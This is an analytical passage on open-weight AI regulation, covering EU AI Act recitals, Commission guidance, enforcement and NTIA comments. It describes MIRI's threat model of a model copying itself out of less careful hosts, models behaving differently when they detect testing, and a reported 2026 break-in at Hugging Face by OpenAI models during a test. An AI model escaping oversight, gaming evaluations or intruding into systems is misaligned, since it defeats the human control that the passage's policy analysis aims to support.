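A law's recitals explain the legislators' reasons and guide its interpretation, but impose no duties. According to Recital 102, open-source software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information ensures a high level of transparency.

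In recital 104, legislators concluded that open models should be excused from "transparency-related requirements". Their argument is based on public scrutiny, because developers need not send the authorities what anyone can already download. But publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright, so the recital keeps the requirements for a training summary and a copyright policy.

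Scrutiny alone can't justify the whole exemption, so innovation has to justify the rest. The exemption waives the technical documentation for authorities, which has to describe the training method, the main design choices, the origin of the data, the computing power and the energy consumed. A person with the weights can test the model in ways that no document would allow, but can't learn most of those facts from the weights. Energy figures, which EleutherAI had trouble with, are one burden that the exemption removes without making anything more transparent.

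These recitals barely reflect the coalition's fear that a few companies will control AI. They mention growth and innovation, but not the argument that open models help prevent such control.

For the limit at systemic risk, recital 104 gives only a negative reason, namely that being transparent and open-source is not a sufficient ground for escaping the Act's duties. The dangers are in recital 110, where legislators refer to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The wording comes almost unchanged from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries had signed at the British AI safety summit on 1 November 2023. The recital goes on to list, among other things:

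- lower barriers to making or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy

The limit therefore rests on both misuse and loss of control. The Act goes further than NTIA, which left misalignment out of its questions, and further than Parliament's own draft of June 2023. Recital 110 is evidence against the claim that the Europeans regulated without saying what they feared.

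It is less clear how much legislators thought publishing a model's weights adds to these dangers. They noted in recital 110 that systemic risk depends partly on how a developer releases a model and on whether people can remove its guardrails. Both points count against open weights. But legislators set no separate test for the marginal risk of releasing weights, and the developer of an open model above the threshold has the same basic duties as the developer of a closed one.

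Legislators made the argument about recall in recital 112, on the duty to notify the Commission. They called early notice especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out after release. This wording understates the difficulty.

### What the Commission clarified in July 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to SCL's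 *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Models trained with less compute usually don't need the open-source exemption, because the duties don't apply to them.

The Commission read "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it restricts users to research or non-commercial purposes, or makes large users obtain separate permission. The Commission did allow narrow safety terms that forbid especially dangerous uses. The developer also must not make money from the model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* also reports this condition. Posting the model in an open repository does not by itself count as making money.

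Many models that people call open fail this test. One is Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). Moonshot lets anyone download the weights but requires companies that sell access to language models to sign a separate agreement once their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. On the Commission's reading, that condition alone should disqualify K3 from the exemption, regardless of its training compute. The innovation argument supports this strict reading better than the scrutiny argument does, because researchers can examine K3's weights just as closely under this licence as under a freer one.

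Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model also generally takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the larger invented model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals uses about 2.4 × 10^19, or one part in 500,000 of the threshold. The hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes therefore does not become a provider, and neither does a person who strips out the safeguards, although other laws may still apply to what he does with the result. Under the AI Act, the original developer has to anticipate that someone may remove the safeguards.

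The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how providers can meet their obligations under the Act. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for a provider to show that it complies. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

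Signatories must adopt safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. This standard is demanding for open weights because refusals that a user can train away will not meet it. The developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without its refusals, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The Code also mentions staged release, in which the developer withholds the weights at first and widens access as it learns how people use the model.

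Signatories must keep monitoring the model after release. A developer of open-weight models cannot study its users' requests, so the Code's other suggestions matter more: incident report forms, rewards for finding faults, and monitoring of code repositories, known malware and public forums. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the authorities, but a developer of open-weight models can report only those it hears about.

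The duty to protect a model's weights against theft ends once the weights are published. The Code also waives it for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. In that waiver the drafters did take marginal risk into account, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign the Code, PPC Land reported. The company said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Mistral signed. Providers that refuse are still bound by the Act, so Meta would have to show in some other way that any model with systemic risk complies.

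### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission again named both misuse and loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

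The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

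Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so some of these letters probably went to open-weight developers, though the Commission has not published a list of recipients. The copyright questions concern duties that the exemption never lifted, so they can apply even to a small open developer. The safety questions cover outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The monitoring questions will be hard to answer for a company whose users run the model on their own machines.

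The EU has also made use of the openness of Chinese models. A Commission spokesman confirmed in LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) that the EU's Joint Research Centre runs them on its own secure computers, without having negotiated special access with their developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing several too, but for the leading American models it depends on access that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have granted. This supports the scrutiny argument, though ENISA did get access to the closed models as well.

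The New York Times found that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit and that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That exemption left the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test, in a legal grey area. The exemption is also awkward for open models, because their developers can withhold them only before release.

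By late November the Commission was still gathering information and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, from evaluations to fines to removal from the market.

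Article 93 lets the Commission ask any provider, including open developers, to withdraw or recall a model. This would work against a closed model, because its provider can cut off European customers in a day. Moonshot could comply by deleting Kimi K3's files from its own page, but a company in Lyon that had already downloaded the weights could keep running them.

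## Comments to the NTIA in favour of open weights

NTIA's comment period closed on 27 March 2024. On 5 April NTIA announced that it had received 332 written comments, but the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. Neither organisation explains the difference. One figure may be a typing error, since only the middle digit differs, or NTIA may have posted late comments after its announcement.

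The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, summarised 31 of the comments, 19 from non-profit organisations and 12 from companies. It counted trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce as non-profits, along with universities and civil liberties groups. Most of the 31 asked NTIA to protect open models, or to restrict them only on solid evidence of harm. But the Initiative campaigns for open source, so its list is a poor guide to what the other 300 or so commenters thought.

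Three arguments recur in the summaries. They are that outsiders can check open models, that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI, and that restrictions would do more harm than good. The ten submissions discussed below, which come from companies that train or host models, think tanks and campaign groups, each make at least one of these arguments. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each argument was. Most of them measured danger as marginal risk, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI urged NTIA to do (Stanford HAI, 2024).

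### More eyes on the weights

On 25 March, 47 organisations and academics sent the Secretary of Commerce a letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. They asked her to protect openness in AI and cited the record of open-source software, which they said was worth more than $8 trillion and formed part of 96 per cent of commercial software. These figures measure how much the software is worth to the companies that use it and how widely they use it, not how safe it is.

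The familiar safety argument is that many people can check published code for faults and fix them. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, noted that other developers can patch old code even if its original developers have lost interest.

Nobody can look through weights in this way. A fairly small language model has 7 billion of them, which would take about 220 years to read at one a second, and the reader would learn almost nothing because a single weight has no meaning on its own. GitHub (2024), which supported open weights, called them "akin to a compiled software library", meaning a program translated into a form that machines can run but people can't easily read. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), an advocacy group's submission, likened publishing weights alone to giving away compiled software without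 its source code. In its comment, *NTIA's Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), CDT warned that "the past of open source is not a promise" of the same benefits from AI.

People can still test a model whose weights they can't read, and having the weights makes testing easier. Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, gave NTIA four reasons why evaluators need them:

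- Some tests require access to a model's internal activity or control of the hardware. Examples are tests for memorised training data and measurements of energy use.
- Developing a new test takes many trial runs, which cost less on a model that researchers run themselves. Hugging Face worked out its tests for bias in image generators this way before applying them to commercial systems.
- Developers' commercial interests can lead them to understate a model's faults, often without meaning to.
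- A company can change the model behind an API at any time, so outsiders can't rely on the results of their tests.

This is a better argument than the analogy with software, and it also explains how open models can make closed ones safer. Hugging Face cited researchers who had used Llama 2 to develop a method for stealing the last layer of a commercial model. An attacker could have used Llama 2 to develop the same method, so the benefit depends on honest researchers finding it first.

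But giving the weights to researchers without publishing them could meet all four reasons. Hugging Face itself told NTIA that a wide range of people could have access without the number being large, because an independent organisation could vet requests for particular research projects. Seger and her co-authors had proposed something similar. Supporters of publication can reply that restricted weights tend to leak, as LLaMA's did. Such leaks are evidence that vetted access is hard to secure, but not that publication is safer.

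Outsiders also need more than the weights. According to the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI wanted people to be able to examine the training process, and especially the training data, for signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use. Hugging Face called datasets "often the most practical artifact of study". Meta released Llama 2 without its training data, so this argument supports fully open projects more than it supports Meta's releases. In the Initiative's summary, EleutherAI concluded that restrictions would be "a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit".

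Once someone finds a fault, developers also have to fix it. By February 2024, 4,560 outside developers had published 12,132 variants of Llama, according to Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). If someone found a fault in the original, Meta could publish a corrected version, but the developers of the variants would have to rebuild theirs. Trivedi and Meysenburg noted that volunteers do much of the maintenance of open-source software, that nobody has found a reliable way to motivate them, and that the problem would probably extend to small specialised models.

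The argument that more eyes make software safer applies only partly to open-weight models. More people can test an open model, and some of those tests are impossible on a closed one. But the argument is convincing for software because people can read and patch the code, and they mostly can't do that with a model's weights.

### Small firms and the cost of training

Meta (2024) told NTIA that an open approach leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market". A larger market can still be concentrated, and Meta was among the few companies that could afford to train leading models. Smaller organisations addressed concentration more directly. Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image generators, warned of "black box" technology operated by "a small cluster of firms". Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted to offset "continued concentrations of power in the hands of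 a few companies".

Their argument starts from the cost of training. Stability AI noted that OpenAI had spent $100 million on training GPT-4, and estimated that training a new language model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers might cost nearly $5 million. A start-up that downloads such a model avoids this cost and pays only to adapt and run it. Garcia and colleagues added that the start-up no longer needs a special relationship with a cloud provider to get started.

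Even customers who never download a model may benefit. GitHub expected competition from open models to lower the price of closed ones, since a company can't charge much for something similar to a free product. Small firms don't have to train their own models for this to work, as long as one published model stays nearly as good as the closed ones.

Stability AI's own figures show that the small firms still depend heavily on the large ones. It counted downloads of the variants that outsiders had built on ten families of open models, and about 98 per cent were of variants of Google's or Meta's models. Without BERT, which people use mainly to analyse and classify text, the share is still 76 per cent, and most of the rest were of variants of Mistral's models. Using a published model is safer than renting one, because Google can't withdraw BERT or start charging for the copies people have. But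 if Google and Meta stopped publishing, the start-ups would be left with models that fell further behind each year.

Garcia and colleagues cited a precedent from 1956, when the Bell System, which dominated American telephony, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license its patents without royalties. This opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents, and small, young companies did most of the innovation that followed. The case shows that access to a dominant firm's technology can help newcomers, but it differs from open weights. The settlement forced Bell to share, whereas Meta publishes by choice. It also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, so newcomers elsewhere didn't have to compete with it. No such rule keeps Google or Meta out of the markets that start-ups enter.

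In a footnote, Garcia and colleagues acknowledged research finding that compulsory licensing fails where a dominant firm has other ways to shut out rivals. Large AI developers have several, including computing power and user data, both of which Garcia and colleagues discussed.

Trivedi and Meysenburg reported a similar objection from the researchers David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, who argued that open models may increase competition in some parts of the industry but are unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing power and specialised hardware. Trivedi and Meysenburg listed this as a risk and didn't directly answer it.

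Hugging Face offered two partial answers. It pointed to the data company Databricks, which had reportedly trained a competitive language model for $10 million, as a sign that cost would not confine the best models to their current developers. That is a low price for one model, but a company that wants to stay competitive has to keep paying for new ones. Hugging Face also noted that people had adapted open models to run on single graphics cards and even ordinary processors, which makes users less dependent on cloud providers. This helps people who use small models more than those who need the largest.

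CDT made a more modest claim. It accepted that open source is "not a silver bullet" for competition and that Google had increased its power with Android, its open-source phone system. But it argued that Apple and Microsoft would be even harder to challenge if Android and other open-source products had never existed. By that standard, publishing weights helps competition if it leaves the market less concentrated than it would otherwise be. The evidence in these comments supports that claim for companies that build products on AI, but gives little reason to expect more competition in training the largest models or supplying the hardware.

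Another of CDT's worries about concentration was "algorithmic monoculture". If most employers screen job applicants with the same closed system, for example, an applicant it unfairly rejects may be turned down everywhere. Open models allow more variety because each employer can adapt its own, but they don't guarantee it. Thousands of products built on Llama can inherit the same bias, which is the problem of spreading flaws that Seger and her co-authors described.

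### The encryption precedent

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a technology think tank in Washington, compared restrictions on open weights to the US government's restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the early 1990s. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy, an open-source program for encrypting messages. The government investigated him for violating the export rules but eventually dropped the case. According to the Center, officials came to see the restrictions as "impractical", because criminals could get the technology anyway, and "counterproductive", because honest people and businesses lost the protection it offered.

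The second point applies readily to open models, which have many lawful uses. The first depends on what a criminal could do without the published version. A good programmer can write an encryption program from a published description of the method, but even someone who knows exactly how to build a capable AI model needs millions of dollars' worth of computing to do it.

GitHub accepted much of this. It said states could train powerful models from scratch, but that individuals and non-state groups "may not be able to recreate such models directly", so published weights might give them something they couldn't otherwise get. Arguments about misuse are mostly about amateurs and small groups, and a restriction might be effective against them.

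Foreign models provide a better argument that restrictions would be futile. The Center for Data Innovation said American policymakers could do little to stop developers abroad from releasing open models, and GitHub said a restriction in one country wouldn't prevent misuse of models from another. They are right if foreign models are about as capable as the American ones that a restriction would remove.

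In that case, the restriction would also harm American users less, since they could download the foreign models too. The main losers would be American developers. The Center worried about them, and about China filling "that void" with models over which the US government would have less influence. This is a reasonable concern about national power, but a restriction might still prevent crime, especially if the foreign models were less capable.

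Trivedi and Meysenburg rejected the related fear that open weights would arm hostile states. They argued that governments such as China's could train their own models and would be wary of American ones. Yet they cited Microsoft's finding that hostile governments were already using ChatGPT. If a government will use a service that an American company can monitor, it has even less reason to avoid a model it can run in private.

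The Center's baseline also shifted. It argued that a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb adds little, because a search engine can find the same instructions. A few lines later, it asked NTIA to concentrate on open models that perform dangerous tasks much better than closed ones. The same model could be a concern under one baseline but not the other.

GitHub argued that the evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions", and relied less on the argument that restrictions would be futile. Unlike most of the other comments in this group, its comment indicated what might change its mind. GitHub supported testing models before release and asked the government's standards agency, NIST, and its new AI Safety Institute to specify the abilities and performance levels that "may weigh against open release". It also suggested that developers of radically new kinds of model consider a staged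 release first.

GitHub also argued that wide use of AI makes society more resilient, because people learn how to protect themselves and have a reason to do it. It dismissed the alternative as "security through obscurity". The argument is plausible for scams and crude hacking, where potential victims can learn what to look for from many clumsy attempts that do limited damage. It is much weaker for weapons, which GitHub also listed among malicious uses, because a single success could kill many people before anyone learned from it.

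### Dangers and remedies

The commenters who favoured open weights did name dangers, and most were specific about at least one.

| Commenter | Dangers discussed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Sexual images made without consent, bias, leaks of private data | Safety measures built in from the start, and rules aimed at particular uses |
| Stability AI | Bias, misinformation and toxic output | Policy that leaves room for small developers as well as large ones |
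| Garcia and colleagues (Public Knowledge) | Disinformation, bias, market power | Product liability, with testing and certification for open models |
| Trivedi and Meysenburg (Open Technology Institute) | Disinformation, child sexual abuse material, hostile states, market power | The same basic rules for open and closed models |
| Center for Data Innovation | Terrorism and other crime | No limits on developing or sharing models, and rules for high-risk uses |
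| GitHub | Malicious use and reckless use | Better evaluation, and rules for finished systems rather than models |

Two of these commenters admitted that open weights had already made some harms worse. Trivedi and Meysenburg called the spread of computer-generated child sexual abuse material a measurable harm and said nobody had a decisive solution. Hugging Face considered sexual images made without consent the most serious risk from new models and said openness affected it disproportionately. It added that the most worrying models were well below the size thresholds then under discussion. NTIA's inquiry covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while Stability AI's image models had about 800 million to 8 billion, so a rule for dual-use foundation models would have missed the harm with the best evidence.

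The remedies proposed in these comments don't always address the dangers they describe. The Center for Data Innovation wrote mostly about terrorists and criminals, but its main example of good regulation was safety rules for self-driving cars, and it asked the government to study models that repeat their training data verbatim. Those measures address careless companies and faulty models rather than criminals. The Center said better countermeasures would often lie closer to the crime, but didn't name one for AI.

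Garcia and colleagues moved from market power to product liability, which makes developers pay for harm caused by defective products. Liability is usually hardest on small firms, the group they wanted to help. They seem to have noticed this tension, because they proposed that duties grow with a company's resources, that tested and certified open models get some protection, and that closed developers meet a higher standard.

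The commenters wrote less about recalling models. GitHub acknowledged that a released model "cannot be fully recalled" and suggested procedures for notifying people when a developer wants to withdraw one. Hugging Face wrote that closed developers may hesitate to withdraw a model when a popular product depends on it, while a hosting site can quickly add warnings, restrict access or remove the files. It conceded that these measures don't work for models that people share directly with one another.

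Loss of control hardly came up. The Center for Data Innovation never mentioned it. Hugging Face didn't mention it in its answers to NTIA's questions about risk, nor did Trivedi and Meysenburg in their sections on risk. NTIA hadn't asked about it directly, so we can infer little from this about what the commenters believed.

GitHub mentioned loss of control once, in a list of research needs, where it wrote that evaluations for malicious use were less developed than those for some other risks, "including loss of control and persuasion". But it had already claimed that all risks from AI systems fall under malicious use or reckless use. A misaligned model used by a careful hospital fits neither category, unless the hospital was reckless to trust it. GitHub also claimed that open weights add no risk in cases of reckless use, which overlooks its own point about recall.

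In two footnotes, GitHub cited the 2023 post *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* as evidence that open weights support safety research. The post's case for open weights depends on misalignment being the main danger, but GitHub's comment was about people who misuse AI or use it carelessly.

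## Comments to the NTIA urging caution

Several AI companies and research groups asked NTIA for more caution about publishing weights. Like Seger and her co-authors, most were more worried about future models than existing ones. They agreed that nobody can take back published weights, but disagreed about what was likely to go wrong after publication.

### OpenAI and the hackers it cut off

OpenAI (2024) built its case around one example, in which it worked with Microsoft to catch state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and disrupted their operations. It told NTIA that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

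The harm in this example is misuse, and the remedy is the developer's control over access, which is part of what "recall" means in this dispute. OpenAI had given the same reason in 2020 for offering GPT-3 through an API, and had also said that sales would help pay for its research.

The example shows that the developer of a closed model can catch hackers who use it. It doesn't show how much the models had helped the hackers, or how much losing access hurt them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in its comment, *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), that Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B appeared competitive with GPT-3.5. Hackers who lost GPT-3.5-Turbo could therefore have downloaded a rough substitute. Cutting off access does little unless the closed model is well ahead of the open ones. GPT-4 was harder to replace, since open models were, by MIRI's estimate,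 about two years behind the best closed ones.

OpenAI mentioned loss of control only indirectly. Its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing catastrophic risks, covers cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, individualised persuasion and "autonomous operation". OpenAI said it wouldn't deploy a model rated high or critical in any of these areas unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium. But it didn't explain how a model operating on its own might cause harm, or why publishing the weights would make that more likely.

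OpenAI acknowledged that the framework needs two changes before it can be applied to open weights. Testers have to try the modifications that a malicious person could make, including fine-tuning, and they can't count on removable safeguards such as filters. OpenAI faced these problems itself when it published an open-weight model in August 2025. MIRI drew the stricter conclusion that, under OpenAI's framework and a similar one from Anthropic, developers shouldn't publish sufficiently powerful models.

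OpenAI wanted developers to carry out these assessments only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. For cheaper models, it said, the assessments could use up a substantial part of the budget and discourage competition. This exemption would spare start-ups the expense, but it assumes that cheap models are fairly safe.

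The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA a reason to doubt that assumption. In a passage that NTIA quoted, the Center described Evo, a DNA model with only 7 billion parameters. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Gene therapists use these viruses, which aren't known to cause disease. The example is therefore evidence that outsiders can easily extend a small model, but not that they had made Evo dangerous.

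### Building defences first

OpenAI told the NTIA that today's most advanced capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely" as algorithms improve and spread and more people get access to computing power. Withholding a model's weights therefore only delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI proposed using that time to strengthen society's defences.

To defend against cyberattacks, OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the same models. For biological weapons, it suggested better screening of synthetic DNA orders and better detection of new outbreaks. A developer that found a severe risk might warn the people affected, or limit access through its API, before releasing the model widely. OpenAI compared this to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until defenders have had time to fix it.

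GitHub had expected wide use of AI to create resilience. OpenAI wanted at least some of the defences in place first, an approach better suited to the threat of biological weapons than GitHub's.

OpenAI's plan depends on having enough time to build defences before open models catch up with closed ones. Commenters' estimates of that lag ran from about six months to MIRI's two years, and by 2026 the Singapore Consensus put it at 3 to 12 months. Three months is enough for a software company to fix a security hole, but hardly enough for a country to rebuild its public health system. OpenAI also gave no test for deciding when defences are good enough, so a developer could use the plan to justify publishing a model too early or never publishing it.

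### MIRI and the careless host

The charge that people in this dispute didn't say what they feared applies least to MIRI. It said at the start of its comment that it would mainly discuss powerful autonomous systems and the loss of human control over them. It distinguished this danger from misuse and said when it expected each to matter.

MIRI considered malicious people the main source of catastrophic risk from existing models. It argued that a model may help more than a search engine, because it can combine information and tailor explanations to a particular user. It also thought that models might make cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns cheaper by automating them.

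Its main concern about future models was that one might copy its own weights to a place where nobody could monitor it. MIRI called this self-exfiltration. Publishing the weights could lead to loss of control as follows:

1. A developer trains a model that is good enough at hacking, or at manipulating people, to copy itself out.
2. The developer runs the model under tight security and close monitoring.
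3. The weights become public.
4. Smaller or less careful organisations run the model without the same precautions.
5. The model escapes from one of them, and people can no longer correct or stop it.

Nobody in this account intends harm, so an analysis that begins with an attacker would miss the risk of escape. That risk depends on how many organisations host the model as well as how careless they are. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of escaping from a careful developer. If 100 organisations run it with the same care, and the risks are independent, the chance that it escapes from at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If less careful organisations each have a 5 per cent chance, 20 of them produce about the same risk. These figures are invented, and the chance for a real model could be zero.

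One weakness in MIRI's account is that it described what a model might be able to do but hardly explained why it would try to escape. Escaping takes misalignment as well as ability, and MIRI mostly linked to other people's work on why advanced AI might be misaligned. Another weakness is that a model whose weights are already public doesn't need to smuggle them out. It does need computers to run on unsupervised, and the largest models need a lot of them, although a model that is good at hacking might be able to steal the computing power.

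MIRI also assumed that the original developer might eventually learn to contain such a model. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's closed models suggests that large developers make mistakes too. The break-in makes closed models look less safe, but it isn't evidence that a model is safer with 100 hosts than with one.

MIRI wanted a different test for each danger. In the test for misuse, evaluators would use fine-tuning and every other feasible improvement to try to get the model to help with a task such as developing a biological weapon. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had seen the model's full abilities, the weights might be safe to publish.

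Testing a model's behaviour doesn't work for an autonomous system, because the model may realise it is being tested and behave differently. MIRI cited Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released that month, as a striking early example. Researchers might instead study the model's internal workings to confirm that it can't, for instance, find security holes. But MIRI said nobody could yet do this reliably, and that someone could add the missing ability later through fine-tuning.

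MIRI wanted developers to publish weights only when they could be confident that doing so would cause no significant harm. It described evidence that would satisfy it about misuse, but none that anyone could yet provide about autonomous systems. For very capable models, the standard therefore amounts to a ban until the science improves. MIRI defended this burden of proof by arguing that developers shouldn't impose extreme risks on people who haven't consented to them.

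MIRI also acknowledged that keeping weights private has a drawback. It called the safety research that outsiders do with open weights an important consideration in favour of making current models more open. For more capable models, it proposed that the government help researchers examine the internals without receiving a copy of the weights. This resembles the structured access that Seger and her co-authors had proposed.

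MIRI was wary of relying on training compute to identify dangerous models. It said the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train in March 2024, the executive order's threshold, an equally capable model would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

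### Google's presumption against some future models

Google had a commercial interest on both sides, because it sold access to its closed Gemini models and had just published the weights of two small Gemma models. It said in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) that the benefits of many open models still outweighed the risks. But it expected that some future models would warrant "a strong presumption against making their weights openly available". It was concerned about these models' capacity for manipulation, deception, cyberattacks and self-replication.

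Two of these, deception and self-replication, could contribute to loss of control. Google had tested Gemma for the ability to replicate on its own, as well as for help with hacking and CBRN weapons, and found nothing alarming. Like OpenAI, though, it didn't explain how an autonomous model would do harm. Its more detailed argument was about recall. It listed six ways in which publishing weights adds risk:

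- Nobody can withdraw the weights.
- Malicious users can fine-tune the model.
- Flaws or malicious code can spread to other companies' products.
- Developers can't apply central fixes for faults such as leaks of personal data.
- The model may turn out to have abilities that nobody noticed at first.
- Several models working together may create a risk that no single developer has assessed.

Only the second requires a malicious user of the model itself. The others mostly involve developers who don't know enough about what they are releasing, or can't fix it afterwards. Google therefore suggested that a developer offer its most capable models through an API for an extended period, and publish the weights only if there were no major safety incidents. This would catch misuse and faults that show up in ordinary service, but it might miss a skill that appears only after someone fine-tunes the weights.

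Google also wanted whoever is closest to a product's final use to bear most of the responsibility for harm. That makes sense when a hospital deploys a model badly, but it does little about anonymous criminals. It also gives developers less reason to be careful about publishing dangerous weights, although Google did want them to follow safety practices.

### Rival states as the main worry

Google's argument for caution didn't rely on the threat from rival states. MIRI mentioned foreign militaries and oppressive regimes only briefly. OpenAI cited hackers who worked with governments, but as an example of malicious users who need to be watched, and it asked for risk assessments and better defences rather than export controls.

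Competition with China, by contrast, was central to *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024). Caleb Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, argued that US controls on chip exports limit China's ability to train large models. If an American company publishes the weights of such a model, Chinese laboratories can download a model they might not have been able to train. He added that governments may gain more than ordinary users, because they may have private data, such as collections of hacking tools, that they can use to fine-tune a model.

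Withers measured the danger against what China could build on its own, so he suggested spreading American models that were roughly as good as China's, or slightly better, while holding back the most advanced. He hoped China would come to depend on American models instead of developing its own.

His own evidence makes that doubtful. He reported that leading Chinese laboratories had copied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models and trained their own to a similar standard, so publication seems to have taught them how to build such models as well as tempting them. The strategy also doesn't account for amateurs. A model no better than China's adds little to China's power, but it could still help someone who has no laboratory.

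Withers expected open models to fall further behind because of rising training costs, growing secrecy and a shortage of good data. If the 2026 estimates are right, open models caught up instead.

### Small delays and clearer threats

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024) had 23 signatories from different sides of the dispute. They included Rishi Bommasani, one of Kapoor's co-authors, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic signed too. All signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit their employers. In July 2026, Anthropic itself opposed blanket bans on open weights and asked regulators to focus on specific risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic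 and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

The signatories recommended a general preference for openness and "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests proportionate to the risk. They distinguished known risks, such as bias and help with weapons, from risks that might emerge as models gain new abilities or act on their own. They argued that publishing weights makes both harder to manage because the developer can't revoke access when someone discovers a new danger.

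Their case for caution therefore rests on the inability to recall weights once they are released, and rival states play no real part in it. They prefer openness largely because it allows scrutiny and could reduce the concentration of power, but they warn that access to weights won't spread power by itself when a few companies hold the computing resources, data and expertise.

They also criticized the government for vagueness, saying it "needs to better articulate its key concerns", including specific threat scenarios. This was fair, because NTIA's request had described the dangers loosely. Without a stated threat, nobody can judge how much friction is enough. A month's delay might be plenty for finding a biased hiring tool but useless for finding a model that hides its abilities.

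The advocacy group Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted firmer action. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of highly capable AI and keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Both measures have to happen before release, so the main concern is probably that released weights can't be recalled. But the summary doesn't define "high-risk", and the same measures would make sense to someone afraid of terrorists, China or the model itself.

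CSET had a more practical suggestion for estimating how soon open models would match closed ones. In a passage that NTIA quoted, it advised asking developers about their models' performance and release plans, though it noted that they might be unwilling to answer and had no duty to. This would help with almost any of the dangers, so readers can't tell from the advice which one CSET had in mind.

### The argument from irreversibility

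A developer can release a delayed model later but can't withdraw published weights, so publishing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one. This argument doesn't show which mistake is more likely.

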